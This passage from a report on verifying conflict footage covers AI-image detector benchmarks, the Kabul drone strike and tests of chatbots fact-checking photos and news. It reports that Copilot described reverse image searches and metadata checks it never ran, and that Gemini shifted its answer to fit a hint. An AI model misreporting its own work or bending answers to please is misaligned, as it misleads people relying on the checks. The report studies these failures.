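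The test includes only fakes that somebody had exposed or disclosed, so it can't measure how well detectors perform on fakes that nobody has identified. Some exposed fakes may be easier to detect than the rest, because people noticed a visible flaw in them. Others may be harder, since investigators could have exposed them by finding the original photograph rather than by spotting a flaw.

*REALIS* (2026) reports an even steeper fall for a detector called RINE, from an AUROC of 0.97 on GenImage to 0.44 on distorted versions of images in the dataset's expert set. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate authentic images as more likely to be fake than fabricated ones.

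Commercial tools and general chatbots have the same difficulty. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models on 100 deliberately hard images, 79 fake and 21 authentic. Most of the images were small and heavily compressed. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Fakes caught | Authentic images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 99% | 86% |
| Reality Defender | 84% | 90% |
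| Gemini | 52% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 100% |
| Hive | 30% | 100% |
| Sightengine | 25% | 100% |
| GPT | 23% | 90% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% | 0% |

GLM-5.2 labeled every authentic image as fake, yet 71% of its labels were correct because most of the images were fake. Hive and Sightengine labeled no authentic images as fake, as in NewsGuard's audit, but here both missed most of the fakes.

Hive's AUROC was 0.90, so it usually scored fakes higher than authentic images, but it scored most fakes below 0.5. A lower threshold would have caught more of them. Lowering the threshold would not be enough for the detectors that Yu and colleagues tested, because their AUROC also fell, which means their scores separated fakes from authentic images less well.

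Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that an organisation could plausibly trust Neural Defend and Reality Defender without human review. This seems too generous. If 5% of the pictures were fake and Neural Defend had the same error rates as in the test, only about 27% of the pictures it labelled fake would actually be fake. The test also included only 21 authentic images and one run of each model, so the true error rates could differ considerably.

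Miyachi and Uys tested their video detector at a threshold suited to a system that must avoid false alarms. It flagged only 1% of the authentic videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of material that circulated in 2024, and caught 24% of the fakes. Its AUROC on the same videos was 0.822, which looks much better but averages over many thresholds that nobody would use in practice.

Good laboratory scores may be weak evidence of skill at spotting forgeries. Pagon and colleagues compared their simple detectors with specialised ones on standard tests. On AI-generated video, theirs had an AUROC of 0.885, against 0.898 for the best specialised detector. On manipulated faces, the figures were 0.797 and 0.830. The encoders in their detectors had never been trained to detect fakes, so general visual features must already have captured much of the difference between real and fake in these tests.

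The specialised detectors may still have learned something more, and general features may be a sensible basis for a detector. But a high score on such a test can't show that a detector will work against a forger who removes the easy differences. Pagon and colleagues propose that people who make a new test first try a simple detector on it.

### Why a trusted detector's misses do more harm

In their Microsoft study, Young and colleagues speculate, based on their own analyses, that company-built detectors may be about 95% accurate on media from known generators if nobody has altered the media to fool them. They also cite research that found off-the-shelf image detectors had a precision (the share of "fake" verdicts that are right) below 70% on difficult tests.

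A determined forger can reduce these figures further. If he can query a detector freely, he can make small changes to a picture and keep each one that lowers its score. Young and colleagues recommend limiting access to trusted partners, restricting the number of queries and hiding the scores. But hiding the scores deprives a system that weighs evidence of useful information, because scores of 0.51 and 0.99 then produce the same verdict. In Microsoft's experiments, training a detector on pictures made to fool it cut the success rate of such attacks from 41% to 2%, but the researchers expect this to stop mainly less sophisticated attackers.

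As a detector improves, people trust it more, so the fakes it misses can do more damage. An analyst who knows that her detector is mediocre will still check the hills in a video against a map. If the detector has been right for a year, she may skip that check and accept a fake it missed.

A better detector can still be worth having. If it misses five fakes in 100 where the old one missed 30, total harm falls as long as each miss does less than six times as much damage as before. The agency can limit the damage by requiring the same independent checks before any high-stakes decision, whatever the detector's result.

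### A mathematical limit on detection

If generated pictures became statistically identical to photographs, no detector could tell them apart from the pixels alone. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, worked out how the limit on detection depends on the remaining difference. They were concerned with text, but their result holds for any two probability distributions, and so also for pictures:

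AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC, as defined above, is the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random authentic item. TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. For any set of possible pictures, such as those with a certain pattern of noise, a generated picture and a photograph each have some probability of belonging to the set. TV is the largest amount by which the first probability can exceed the second for any set. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

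The images a detector labels fake form one such set, so the share of fakes it catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. The formula follows from this limit. For example, if TV is 0.5, a detector that flags no authentic pictures catches at most half the fakes. As the false positive rate rises from 0 to 0.5, this maximum rises from 50% to 100%, averaging 75%, and it stays at 100% after that. The AUROC is the average share caught over all false positive rates, so it is at most (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875, which matches the formula's 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125.

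If the total variation distance between authentic and fake pictures is 0.5, a detector can reach an AUROC of 0.875, but one that flags 1% of authentic pictures can catch at most 51% of fakes. If 5% of pictures are fake, at most 73% of its flags are correct.

The bound does not specify the value of TV, so it does not show that detection is hopeless today. Nobody can measure TV directly for all photographs and all generated pictures. It may differ between generators, and a forger can try to reduce it by imitating authentic material more closely. Existing detectors may fall well short of the limit, in which case better training would still help.

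The limit also applies to one item at a time. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that enough samples from the same source make detection possible, however small the difference between the two distributions. Suppose the total variation distance is 0.2 for a single picture, and the best detector flags 60% of generated pictures and 40% of authentic ones. A flag is then poor evidence about one picture. But if an account has posted 101 pictures, either all generated or all authentic, a majority verdict is right about 98% of the time. This assumes independent errors, which 101 frames of the same bridge clip would not produce.

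The bound also doesn't cover evidence that changes the comparison. A watermark can make generated pictures easy to distinguish from real ones, which raises the total variation distance (TV) between them. A map, a second camera or a signed record from the drone provides information that isn't in the pixels.

### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

Many people ask a general chatbot whether an image or video is real, and an AI system that reads feeds might ask another model. For *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), NewsGuard made 20 videos of false claims with OpenAI's generator Sora. NewsGuard removed the visible watermark with a free online tool, then asked three chatbots both whether each video was real and whether it was AI-generated.

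When NewsGuard tested chatbots on videos without watermarks, Grok failed to identify the video as AI-generated in 38 of 40 answers, ChatGPT in 37 and Gemini in 31, counting refusals to answer as failures. With the watermark left in place, Grok still failed 30% of the time and ChatGPT 7.5%, while Gemini made no errors. Grok mistook one watermark for the logo of "Sora News", which doesn't exist.

The chatbots seldom warned users about this weakness. In 2.5% of the tests, ChatGPT mentioned that it could not detect AI-generated content. Gemini did so in 10% and Grok in 13%. An OpenAI spokesman acknowledged to NewsGuard that ChatGPT lacks this ability. In a few cases the chatbots offered support for the fakes. ChatGPT and Gemini said that news sources confirmed, or were consistent with, an invented arrest of a six-year-old by American immigration officers.

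NewsGuard included no authentic videos in its test, so a chatbot that called everything fake would have had a perfect score. The test measured how often the chatbots missed fakes, but not how often they mistook authentic videos for fakes. It is also some months old. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* presumes that the models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.

Over five months from February, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about claims it was investigating, and counted 39 major errors. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro called authentic footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, and repeated this after Full Fact had published its correction. Full Fact did not report how many answers it checked, so the error rate is unknown.

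Google and OpenAI objected to Full Fact's method. Google said that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel meant for developers, and that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when Google tested them later. That retest came after Full Fact had contacted Google, and possibly after the relevant fact-checks had appeared online. Full Fact saw several chatbots correct themselves by citing its articles. OpenAI pointed out that some prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the image or video files.

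Yu and colleagues found in an October 2026 test that newer models do better on still images. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the authentic photographs. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, caught 57% and flagged 3.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 40.5% and flagged 1.7%. The first two balance catching fakes against false alarms better than any of the ten specialised detectors, but they still miss about four fakes in ten.

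Some of the models' success came from clues outside the image. Yu and colleagues had both the original post and a version cropped to the image for 126 of the fakes. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 62% of these fakes in the full posts and 34% after cropping, while Gemini caught 78% and 60%. Captions, comments and visible watermarks in a post can reveal a fake, but they can also mislead, because a forger can write the caption.

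Knowledge of past events helps too. Kimi recognised a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly by using the fact that the sign had survived the wildfire. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the same picture, judging the light and terrain consistent with a real fire. Neither model could use past events to check a clip of a bridge that a missile may have hit an hour ago, because until someone publishes a reliable account, the model has only the clip and any accompanying text.

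## Genuine footage given the wrong meaning

A clip can pass every test for forgery and still mislead a system, because the system has to interpret what the pixels show about the world. In the bridge example, misread clips were twice as common as fabricated ones. Fact-checkers see the same problem in real clips. Full Fact's *Viral clip shows Bangladesh coast not ships stuck in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) covers a video said to show hundreds of stranded ships. The shoreline did not match the strait's because the video showed the coast at Chittagong, thousands of kilometres away.

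### Five steps from pixels to a motive

Interpreting footage takes five steps. For the bridge clip, the system detects objects (a plume of smoke and a vehicle), identifies them (the vehicle is a lorry), and determines the place and time (the named bridge, this morning). It then infers what is happening (a missile has hit the bridge) and why (an army wants to cut the supply road).

If each of the five steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole interpretation is right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). At 90% per step, that falls to about 59%.

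The answer changes if errors at different steps are not independent. The whole interpretation is right 95% of the time if the same difficult clips cause the errors at every step, and 75% of the time if no clip causes more than one error. Real errors often cluster, because a system that has put a clip in the wrong country will then look for the wrong army. Clustering leaves more clips with no errors, but the remaining mistakes are harder to notice because the parts of a false story are consistent with each other.

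A recognition program's 95% score for "lorry" applies only to the second step. The system can also avoid errors at the last step by not inferring a motive when it only has to choose a route.

### Recognising objects from the air

The higher a drone flies, the less detail a recognition program has to analyse. If a camera points straight down, with a 60-degree field of view and 3,840 pixels across the frame, each pixel covers about 3 centimetres of ground at 100 metres, and a 4.5-metre car is 150 pixels long. At 1,000 metres, the car is 15 pixels long and a person seen from above is one or two pixels wide. Many programs shrink the frame before they analyse it. Reducing the width to 1,280 pixels would leave the car only five pixels long.

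A zoom lens restores detail but shows less of the surroundings. Haze and rain lower contrast, and snow hides road markings and colours. Thermal cameras work in the dark, but they can lose an object that is the same temperature as the ground, which often happens around sunrise and sunset. Trees and roofs hide parts of objects, and a program that follows a car under a row of trees may start following a different car on the other side.

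Unfamiliar scenes cause a different kind of error. Many recognition programs assign labels from a fixed list. If the list has no entry for a smoke pot, the program may give it the nearest available label, sometimes with a high score.

A single accuracy figure can therefore mislead. Suppose a program identifies 95% of vehicles correctly in clear weather and 60% in fog. If one test picture in ten is foggy, the program's overall accuracy is 91.5%. On a foggy morning, the system should use 60%. With that figure at the second step and 95% at each of the other four, the whole interpretation is right only 49% of the time.

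Operators can measure these rates on their own footage, sorted by height and weather, as long as it comes from many separate flights.

### The Kabul drone strike

Even a sharp picture can't show what is inside a closed container. On 29 August 2021, American analysts followed a car through Kabul by drone for eight hours and concluded that it carried a bomb. The missile they called for killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

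Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. In a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021), General Kenneth McKenzie said that in the 36 hours before the strike, his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks. Several indicated that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, would use a white Toyota Corolla. Up to six drones were watching a compound that analysts linked to the group when a white Corolla drove in at 8:52 a.m.

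The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer for the American aid group Nutrition and Education International. Michigan Public (2021) reported that separate investigations by *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* found no evidence of explosives in his car. The table compares the analysts' interpretations with later explanations from McKenzie's briefing, the *Times* reporting and a later *Times* investigation, as summarized by IRE (2021), an association of investigative reporters.

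| What the video showed | What the analysts took it to mean | Later explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The car stopped at the watched compound and the men in it received a bag | Contact with ISIS-K planners | Ahmadi was collecting a colleague's computer |
| Three men unloaded bags and jugs at another compound | It coincided with a report that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies | The compound included the aid group's office |
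| Men loaded the boot in the afternoon | Explosives | Canisters of water for Ahmadi's family |
| A man approached the parked car in a third compound | A co-conspirator | The compound was Ahmadi's home |
| A large fireball followed the missile | Explosives in the car | Most likely gas from a propane tank behind it |

The analysts got the early steps largely right but were wrong about what the men were doing and why. They identified the car's make and colour, and they knew where it was to the minute. When a reporter asked whether they had confused two cars, McKenzie replied that they had chosen this one because it stopped at the watched compound, and that they had followed it all day.

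McKenzie still maintained that ISIS-K used the first compound, and he said someone fired rockets from it at the airport the next day. The IRE summary describes it only as a supposed hideout. Even if McKenzie was right, the stop there gave the analysts a reason to investigate the car but didn't prove what it carried.

An aid worker's day can include most of the same actions as a bomber's, so each action should have changed the analysts' belief only a little. In an invented example, the car starts with a one in 1,000 chance of carrying a bomb, and the analysts then see five actions that are each 1.5 times as likely from a bomber as from an aid worker. If the observations are independent, they raise the probability to less than 1%. If the analysts wrongly treat each action as four times as likely from a bomber, they arrive at 51%. Confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret ambiguous evidence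 as support for an existing belief, can build up in this way over a day of watching.

McKenzie stressed that the strike was not rushed. But eight more hours of video would not have helped much if both explanations predicted the same errands. He also said the threat left no time to establish a "pattern of life", the normal routine of the people in the car, which might have helped distinguish the explanations. Finding out who occupied the second compound would have been a better test than counting jugs. McKenzie said the military "now" knew the compound included an aid group's office, which suggests the analysts did not know this at the time.

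The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). He found no violation of law and no criminal negligence. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes him blaming "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". His full report is classified, so outsiders can't check how he weighed each cause.

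CBS News reported that Said's team found a child visible in the video two minutes before the launch, but that nobody involved had noticed the child at the time. They failed at the first step, detecting that somebody was there. *Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike*, by Savage, Schmitt and colleagues, reported that the declassified footage was fuzzy and hard to interpret in real time.

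The strike team learned more from the video when they looked for signs of civilians. After reports of civilian deaths arrived, they reviewed the footage and found partly obscured figures moving in the compound. According to military documents that *The New York Times* obtained, analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes and concluded within three hours that at least three children had died. Truthout's *Report Reveals US Lied About Afghan Civilians Killed in 2021 Drone Strike* contrasts these assessments with the military's early public claim of "no indications" that the strike had harmed civilians.

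Said warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from this one, which took place under unusual pressure. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his findings were too narrow and that the case raises questions about the drone programme's basic methods. The strike shows that watching authentic live video for hours can leave several people more confident of something false, though one case can't show how often such errors happen.

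A vision model could make the same mistake if its instructions included the warning about a white Corolla. Designers can reduce the risk by having one model describe the video with no mention of the expected threat in its input. A second model can then list innocent explanations and suggest an observation that would distinguish them from the threat. Both models may still miss a figure that is only two pixels wide.

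### Ten news photographs and seven chatbots

Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes a test that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran that year. The researchers chose ten photographs by agency photojournalists of the kinds of events that often attract false claims. They asked seven chatbots whether each picture was real and who took it, where and when.

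An answer passed only if it gave the correct place, date and photographer. Fourteen of 280 queries (5%) produced such an answer. The newest model, GPT-5, passed just over a quarter of the time.

The standard was stricter than a route planner needs, because the agency does not need to know who took an image. The chatbots did best on places, followed by dates and then photographers. But the photographs were also easier to identify than a new drone clip would be. News outlets had published them widely, often with a credit, so a person could find the answer through an ordinary reverse image search.

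A reverse image search looks for pictures with a matching visual fingerprint. Most of the chatbots instead described the picture in words and searched for those words, but many pictures can fit one description. One OpenAI model mistook a wrecked kitchen, photographed in Morocco after the 2023 earthquake, for a kitchen damaged by shelling in Ukraine, because both pictures showed a partly collapsed ceiling.

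Two chatbots used similar clues in a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia, Spain, and reached different answers. Perplexity used a number plate, the architecture and the muddy brown water to identify the right city and date, and eventually the photographer. This was the only one of the ten pictures that Perplexity got right. Grok identified many of the same details but gave too much weight to a "Venice Beach" T-shirt. Because the other clues suggested Europe, it answered Venice, Italy.

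An error about the place often led to errors about the date and photographer. Longer searches produced more answers but not necessarily more correct ones.

Microsoft's Copilot made up its checks when asked about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar. Its answer described extracting metadata that did not exist, running three reverse image searches and modelling the sun's position. It concluded that John Smith had taken the picture at St Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. A system should therefore count a check as done only if its own log contains the tool's output, even if a model's answer mentions the tool.

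The chatbots also noticed details that people might miss. Most could read out-of-focus text behind police officers in Los Angeles, which helped them find the exact location. The same article cites an investigation by the open-source research group Bellingcat, in which three OpenAI models were better than Google Lens, a visual search tool, at working out where pictures were taken.

Newer models still make these mistakes. In Full Fact's 2026 chatbot trial, about ten of the listed errors involved authentic footage or pictures matched with the wrong place, date or event. Grok and ChatGPT said a fire near Glasgow Central Station was in Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT added a street name and an exact date. Three models said a gas explosion in Russia was in Belfast.

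AI models can misdate footage even when its location is easy to identify. Three Gemini models and ChatGPT mistook footage of a London march in September 2025 for a march by the same movement in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the error after Full Fact had published its correction. The trial's overall error rate is unknown, so its results don't show whether these models are better than the ones the Tow Center tested.

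### The graves at Minab

On 3 March 2026 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of dozens of newly dug graves. He said they were for more than 160 girls killed when American and Israeli forces bombed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Some X users, several of them relying on Grok, replied that the picture came from Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. RTVE's *No es Indonesia en la pandemia, son fotos actuales de tumbas* (2026) reports that Grok had placed it at Rorotan cemetery in Jakarta in July 2021.

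*The Guardian* showed Gemini the same photograph, according to Sky TG24's *Strage di bambine in Iran, l'AI non riconosce la foto delle tombe* (2026). Gemini first placed it in Turkey after the 2023 earthquake. When the newspaper challenged it, Gemini apologised and placed the photograph in Gaza in November 2023. After a hint that the photograph came from Iran, Gemini suggested Tehran during the pandemic, then an earthquake in southern Iran. The last answer was close on location but wrong about the event. Asking a model to look again is a poor check if its new answer mostly follows the hint in the question.

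Grok has misidentified other authentic pictures in a similar way. RTÉ reported that it attributed footage from the Minab school to Kabul in 2021. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025) reports that it attributed a 2025 photograph of hunger in Gaza to Iraq in 2014.

People often recycle dramatic war pictures, so guessing that one is old can be reasonable. But if the Minab photograph had been published in 2021, an older copy should exist, and that can be checked. Grok linked to photographs by AFP and Getty Images as support, but RTVE compared them and found that they showed different graves.

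RTVE's reverse image search found no copy from before the war. A wider photograph of the same scene showed a blue-roofed building that also appears beside Minab's cemetery in satellite images. Another picture, from the news agency WANA, showed the same building in the background. The open-source researcher Tal Hagin had already posted the location on X.

The roof established the place but not the date, since it had presumably stood there for some time. The lack of earlier copies was weaker evidence that the graves were new. Later visitors to the site provided more evidence. PBS's *The Iranian school struck in the war's earliest attacks* includes an Associated Press photograph of a woman at the schoolchildren's graveyard. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a separate section of the cemetery for the school's dead, with a photograph on every grave.

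None of this confirmed every detail of Araghchi's post. A banner that the *Inquirer* reported seeing at the school listed 47 girls, 73 boys and 26 teachers and staff as dead, with three more children missing. If the banner is right, his figure of "more than 160 girls" was wrong, even though the photograph was authentic and from the place he gave. The graves also can't show who fired the missiles. RTÉ reports that separate analysis by news organisations and Bellingcat suggests American forces did.

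### Looking for earlier copies

If a copy of a clip existed before an event, the clip can't show that event. Full Fact's *Old videos of 2025 Philippines earthquake* (2026) discusses a video of young people reacting to an earthquake, which people shared as footage of the Indonesian earthquake of 15 August 2026. A copy from 2025 is enough to disprove such a caption, whatever the video looks like.

Software detects old footage well when a search engine has indexed an earlier copy. A search that finds nothing is less informative. Suppose that half of all clips are old and that a search finds an earlier copy for 70% of those. If the search finds none for a particular clip, the probability that the clip is old falls only from 50% to 23%.

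A search can also return the false caption along with the picture. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) tested the automatic summaries that Google Lens shows above its results. One summary placed a crowd on Dover Beach in England, but the footage appeared to show a beach in Goa, India. Another identified an aircraft taking off from Heathrow in May 2024 as the Air India plane that crashed in June 2025.

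Google blamed the search results, which included social media posts that paired the matching picture with a false claim. A system should therefore rely more on the copies' dates than on their captions.

### Matching landmarks

When no earlier copy settles the matter, a checker can compare the scene with maps and street photographs. Full Fact's *From London to Java* (2025) describes a search that took hours. A video on X showed women in niqabs, veils that leave only the eyes uncovered, walking past a brick wall. The caption said they were in London. A reverse image search led to a TikTok video tagged with an Islamic boarding school in Temboro, on the Indonesian island of Java.

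At that stage, Full Fact had only conflicting claims from two accounts. It found similar clips that showed a sign and clearer buildings, told ChatGPT about the school, and asked for the coordinates of that scene. The coordinates led to a match on Google Street View, but for a different spot from the one in the disputed clip. ChatGPT and other models could not locate the disputed clip itself.

After ChatGPT helped confirm the general area, a human fact-checker found the exact place by looking for a fairly straight street with an angled entrance in the wall, trees and a tiled building with green window lintels. Satellite images showed a likely street on the east side of the school's campus, and Street View confirmed it.

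The strength of such a match depends on how many places the checker searched. Suppose five features each occur on one street in ten, independently. About one street in 100,000 then has all five. A chance match is very unlikely among the 300 streets of a town, but there should be about ten among a million streets in a country. In practice, features such as roof tiles and window frames often go together in one region, so chance matches are more common than this calculation suggests.

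A checker who already favours one location can also repeat the analysts' error in Kabul and notice only the similarities. It helps to list the clip's features before opening the map, and to look for anything that should be visible at the proposed location but is missing from the clip.

### Shadows and weather

Shadows can test a claimed time. On level ground,

tan(height of the sun) = height of the object / length of its shadow

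where the height of the sun is its angle above the horizon. If a ten-metre lamp post on the bridge casts a ten-metre shadow, the sun is 45 degrees up, so nobody filmed the clip at dawn. At dawn the shadow would be many times longer than the post.

The direction of a shadow helps too. In Jakarta in July, the sun stays in the northern half of the sky all day, so shadows point towards the southern half of the compass. In Minab in early March, the sun stays in the southern half and shadows point towards the northern half. Shadows in the photograph of the graves could have helped to distinguish the two cemeteries if the checker knew which way was north in the picture. The checker could work that out by matching the paths and buildings to a map of each cemetery.

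Software can calculate the sun's position very accurately for any place and time, but measuring a shadow in a slanted, compressed picture is much less accurate. The method also can't identify the year, and it usually gives two possible dates within a year. For example, the sun follows almost the same path on 3 March as around 10 October.

A program can also look up the recorded weather, which is more useful for rejecting a caption than for confirming one. If it rained heavily at the bridge all morning and the clip shows dry roads under a clear sky, the caption is almost certainly wrong. If the clip and the record both show a dry day, and 70% of days there are dry, the match multiplies the odds that the caption is right by at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4. If both show fog, and fog occurs there on one day in 20, the match multiplies the odds by up to 20. Both figures assume that anyone writing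 a false caption would not have chosen the date to fit the weather.

### Satellites and people on the spot

A satellite image of almost any age can show where a bridge is, but only images from before and after the claimed strike can show when the damage appeared. Clouds may hide the bridge on the day needed. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres across at best, which may be enough to show a missing span but not a hole in the road. Software can align two images and mark the differences, but these may include a new shadow or a parked convoy. The software then has to go through the same five steps as for drone video.

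In Kabul, the driver's identity became public because reporters went to the site. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint of the *Times* investigation, *In U.S. drone strike, evidence suggests no ISIS bomb*, includes a photograph of Ahmadi's ruined front gate taken the day after the strike. Interviews with people at his home and workplace could establish what he did for a living, which eight hours of drone surveillance had not revealed.

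An AI system can't visit the bridge, but it can ask somebody who is there for evidence that an old clip could not contain. For example, it could ask a driver to film the third lamp post from the eastern end, then turn the camera towards the middle span without stopping the recording. The agency must be able to confirm the driver's identity and location independently, and the driver must be able to stop safely. The agency may learn more from a minute of new video than from another hour analysing the first clip.

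## News reports read by language models

The relief agency's system also has three news articles about the bridge. A language model can read them in a second, but it has even less direct access to the bridge than an analyst watching drone video, because it relies on what someone else saw or heard about and then wrote down.

### What the model has to go on

A language model learns about events from text rather than by observing them. It is trained on a huge collection of text, which its developers stop adding to on a date called the training cutoff. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and these normally stay the same until the developers train it again. Everything the model can recall about the world comes from these weights. It can also use the text it is given, which may include a question, a pasted article and the day's date. If its developers have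 connected it to a search engine, it can add web pages to that text.

A language model's weights go out of date without any sign of it. Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found many accurate answers, but also old information presented as current. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots also gave a weekly allowance for asylum seekers that the government had replaced in June 2025.

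### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

Early on 3 January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026) covered the day's events up to his arrival in New York.

According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, the magazine *Wired* asked the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with the search service Perplexity, why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and attributed the supposed confusion to sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity answered that no credible reporting supported the question and that any such claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

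Claude also had no information about a capture at first, but it searched the web and reported what had happened. Gemini got the news right too. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom *Wired* consulted, pointed out in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that accurate reports were already online when *Wired* asked its question.

*Wired* said the wrong answers were expected because the version of ChatGPT it used had a training cutoff in September 2024. The Tow Center disagreed in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI had probably not retrained the underlying model in two days, so an old cutoff could not by itself explain the earlier denial.

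The Tow Center blamed automatic routing. Because searching takes time and money, chatbot companies use routing to determine from the question and its context whether the model needs to search. Perplexity's spokesman told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which the Tow Center took to mean that the system spent less computing power on it. If so, chatbots may check news less the more surprising it is.

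Marcus found ChatGPT's answer corrected within a couple of hours and suspected that OpenAI staff had patched it, but the retest can't confirm this. The routing may also have worked differently by chance, or because many more people were asking about Venezuela. The Tow Center's main point holds under any of these explanations, because every chatbot in the test had a cutoff before the raid and some still answered correctly.

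### How surprise turns into denial

In any text from before September 2024, Maduro was in office and no American force had captured him. If a question contradicts this, either the situation has changed or the person asking is mistaken. A model that doesn't search has to choose between these explanations using old text, which contains many false rumours about the sudden fall of presidents.

The lack of any report in the training data should not have affected the choice. Text that ends in September 2024 contains no account of a raid in January 2026, whether or not the raid took place, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence against the event.

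The model should also have given surprising news a higher probability because its training data was old. Suppose some kind of upheaval has a one in 5,000 chance of happening on any given day. About 460 days passed between the end of September 2024 and the raid, so the chance of at least one such upheaval in that time is nearly 9%. A model that judges the claim as if only one day had passed since its cutoff starts from a probability hundreds of times too low.

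Perplexity's answer contained a similar mistake about dates. It correctly described Maduro as president as of late 2025, but treated this as a reason to doubt that he had been captured the following January. A model working in a real computer system can make the same kind of error if it dismisses the system as a test because something in it looks unlikely.

U.S. forces did capture Nicolás Maduro, but fabricated pictures made the news from Caracas harder to judge. Images that seemed to show guards escorting him across an airfield spread on social media that day. *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, from the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight, used a watermark detector to show that Google's tools had created some of them.

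### When chatbots accept false reports

Chatbots also make the opposite error of repeating false news. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested for this in mid-July 2026, and NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes the method in detail.

NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that China, Iran and Russia, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question about whether the event had happened and a leading question about why it had happened. After Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv, for example, one leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access, and NPR collected the first page of results from four search engines, along with the AI summaries that three of them sometimes show at the top.

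NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Answers that did only some of these counted as muddled, and answers that did none counted as complete failures. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood.

In an NPR test, chatbots debunked foreign propaganda stories about three quarters of the time, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, which Abu-Fadel (2026) edited from an AI-written draft. The chatbots failed to challenge the story in 12 of 180 answers (7%), and the search engines in 18 of 120 pages (15%). The remaining chatbot answers, roughly 33, were muddled. AI summaries did worse than ordinary search links, and Bing's summaries failed more often than not.

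A language model's warning about a dubious claim can come too late in its answer. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report, and the claim came from a video that imitated its branding. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

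Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the failed answers contained useful context and links. Most people don't ask about obscure propaganda, which limits how far the figures apply, but an AI system that reads war news would encounter it often.

Earlier NewsGuard audits had worse results. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The rate was above 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026, according to *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). These figures and NPR's can't establish a trend because the chatbots, claims and counting methods differed.

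The rise between 2024 and 2025 came as the chatbots stopped declining to answer. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that they declined to answer 31% of the questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after their makers had added live web search. If every answer they gave either repeated or rejected the false claim, the share of correct rejections also rose, from 51% to 65%.

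Language models also have trouble with questions that contain a small factual error. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models over 14 days in February 2026 with 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on each day's BBC reports. For some questions about American and Canadian news, the researchers changed one detail, such as who had made a statement. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that four leading models answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly. On the altered questions, Grok 4's accuracy fell to 70% and GPT-5's to 19%.

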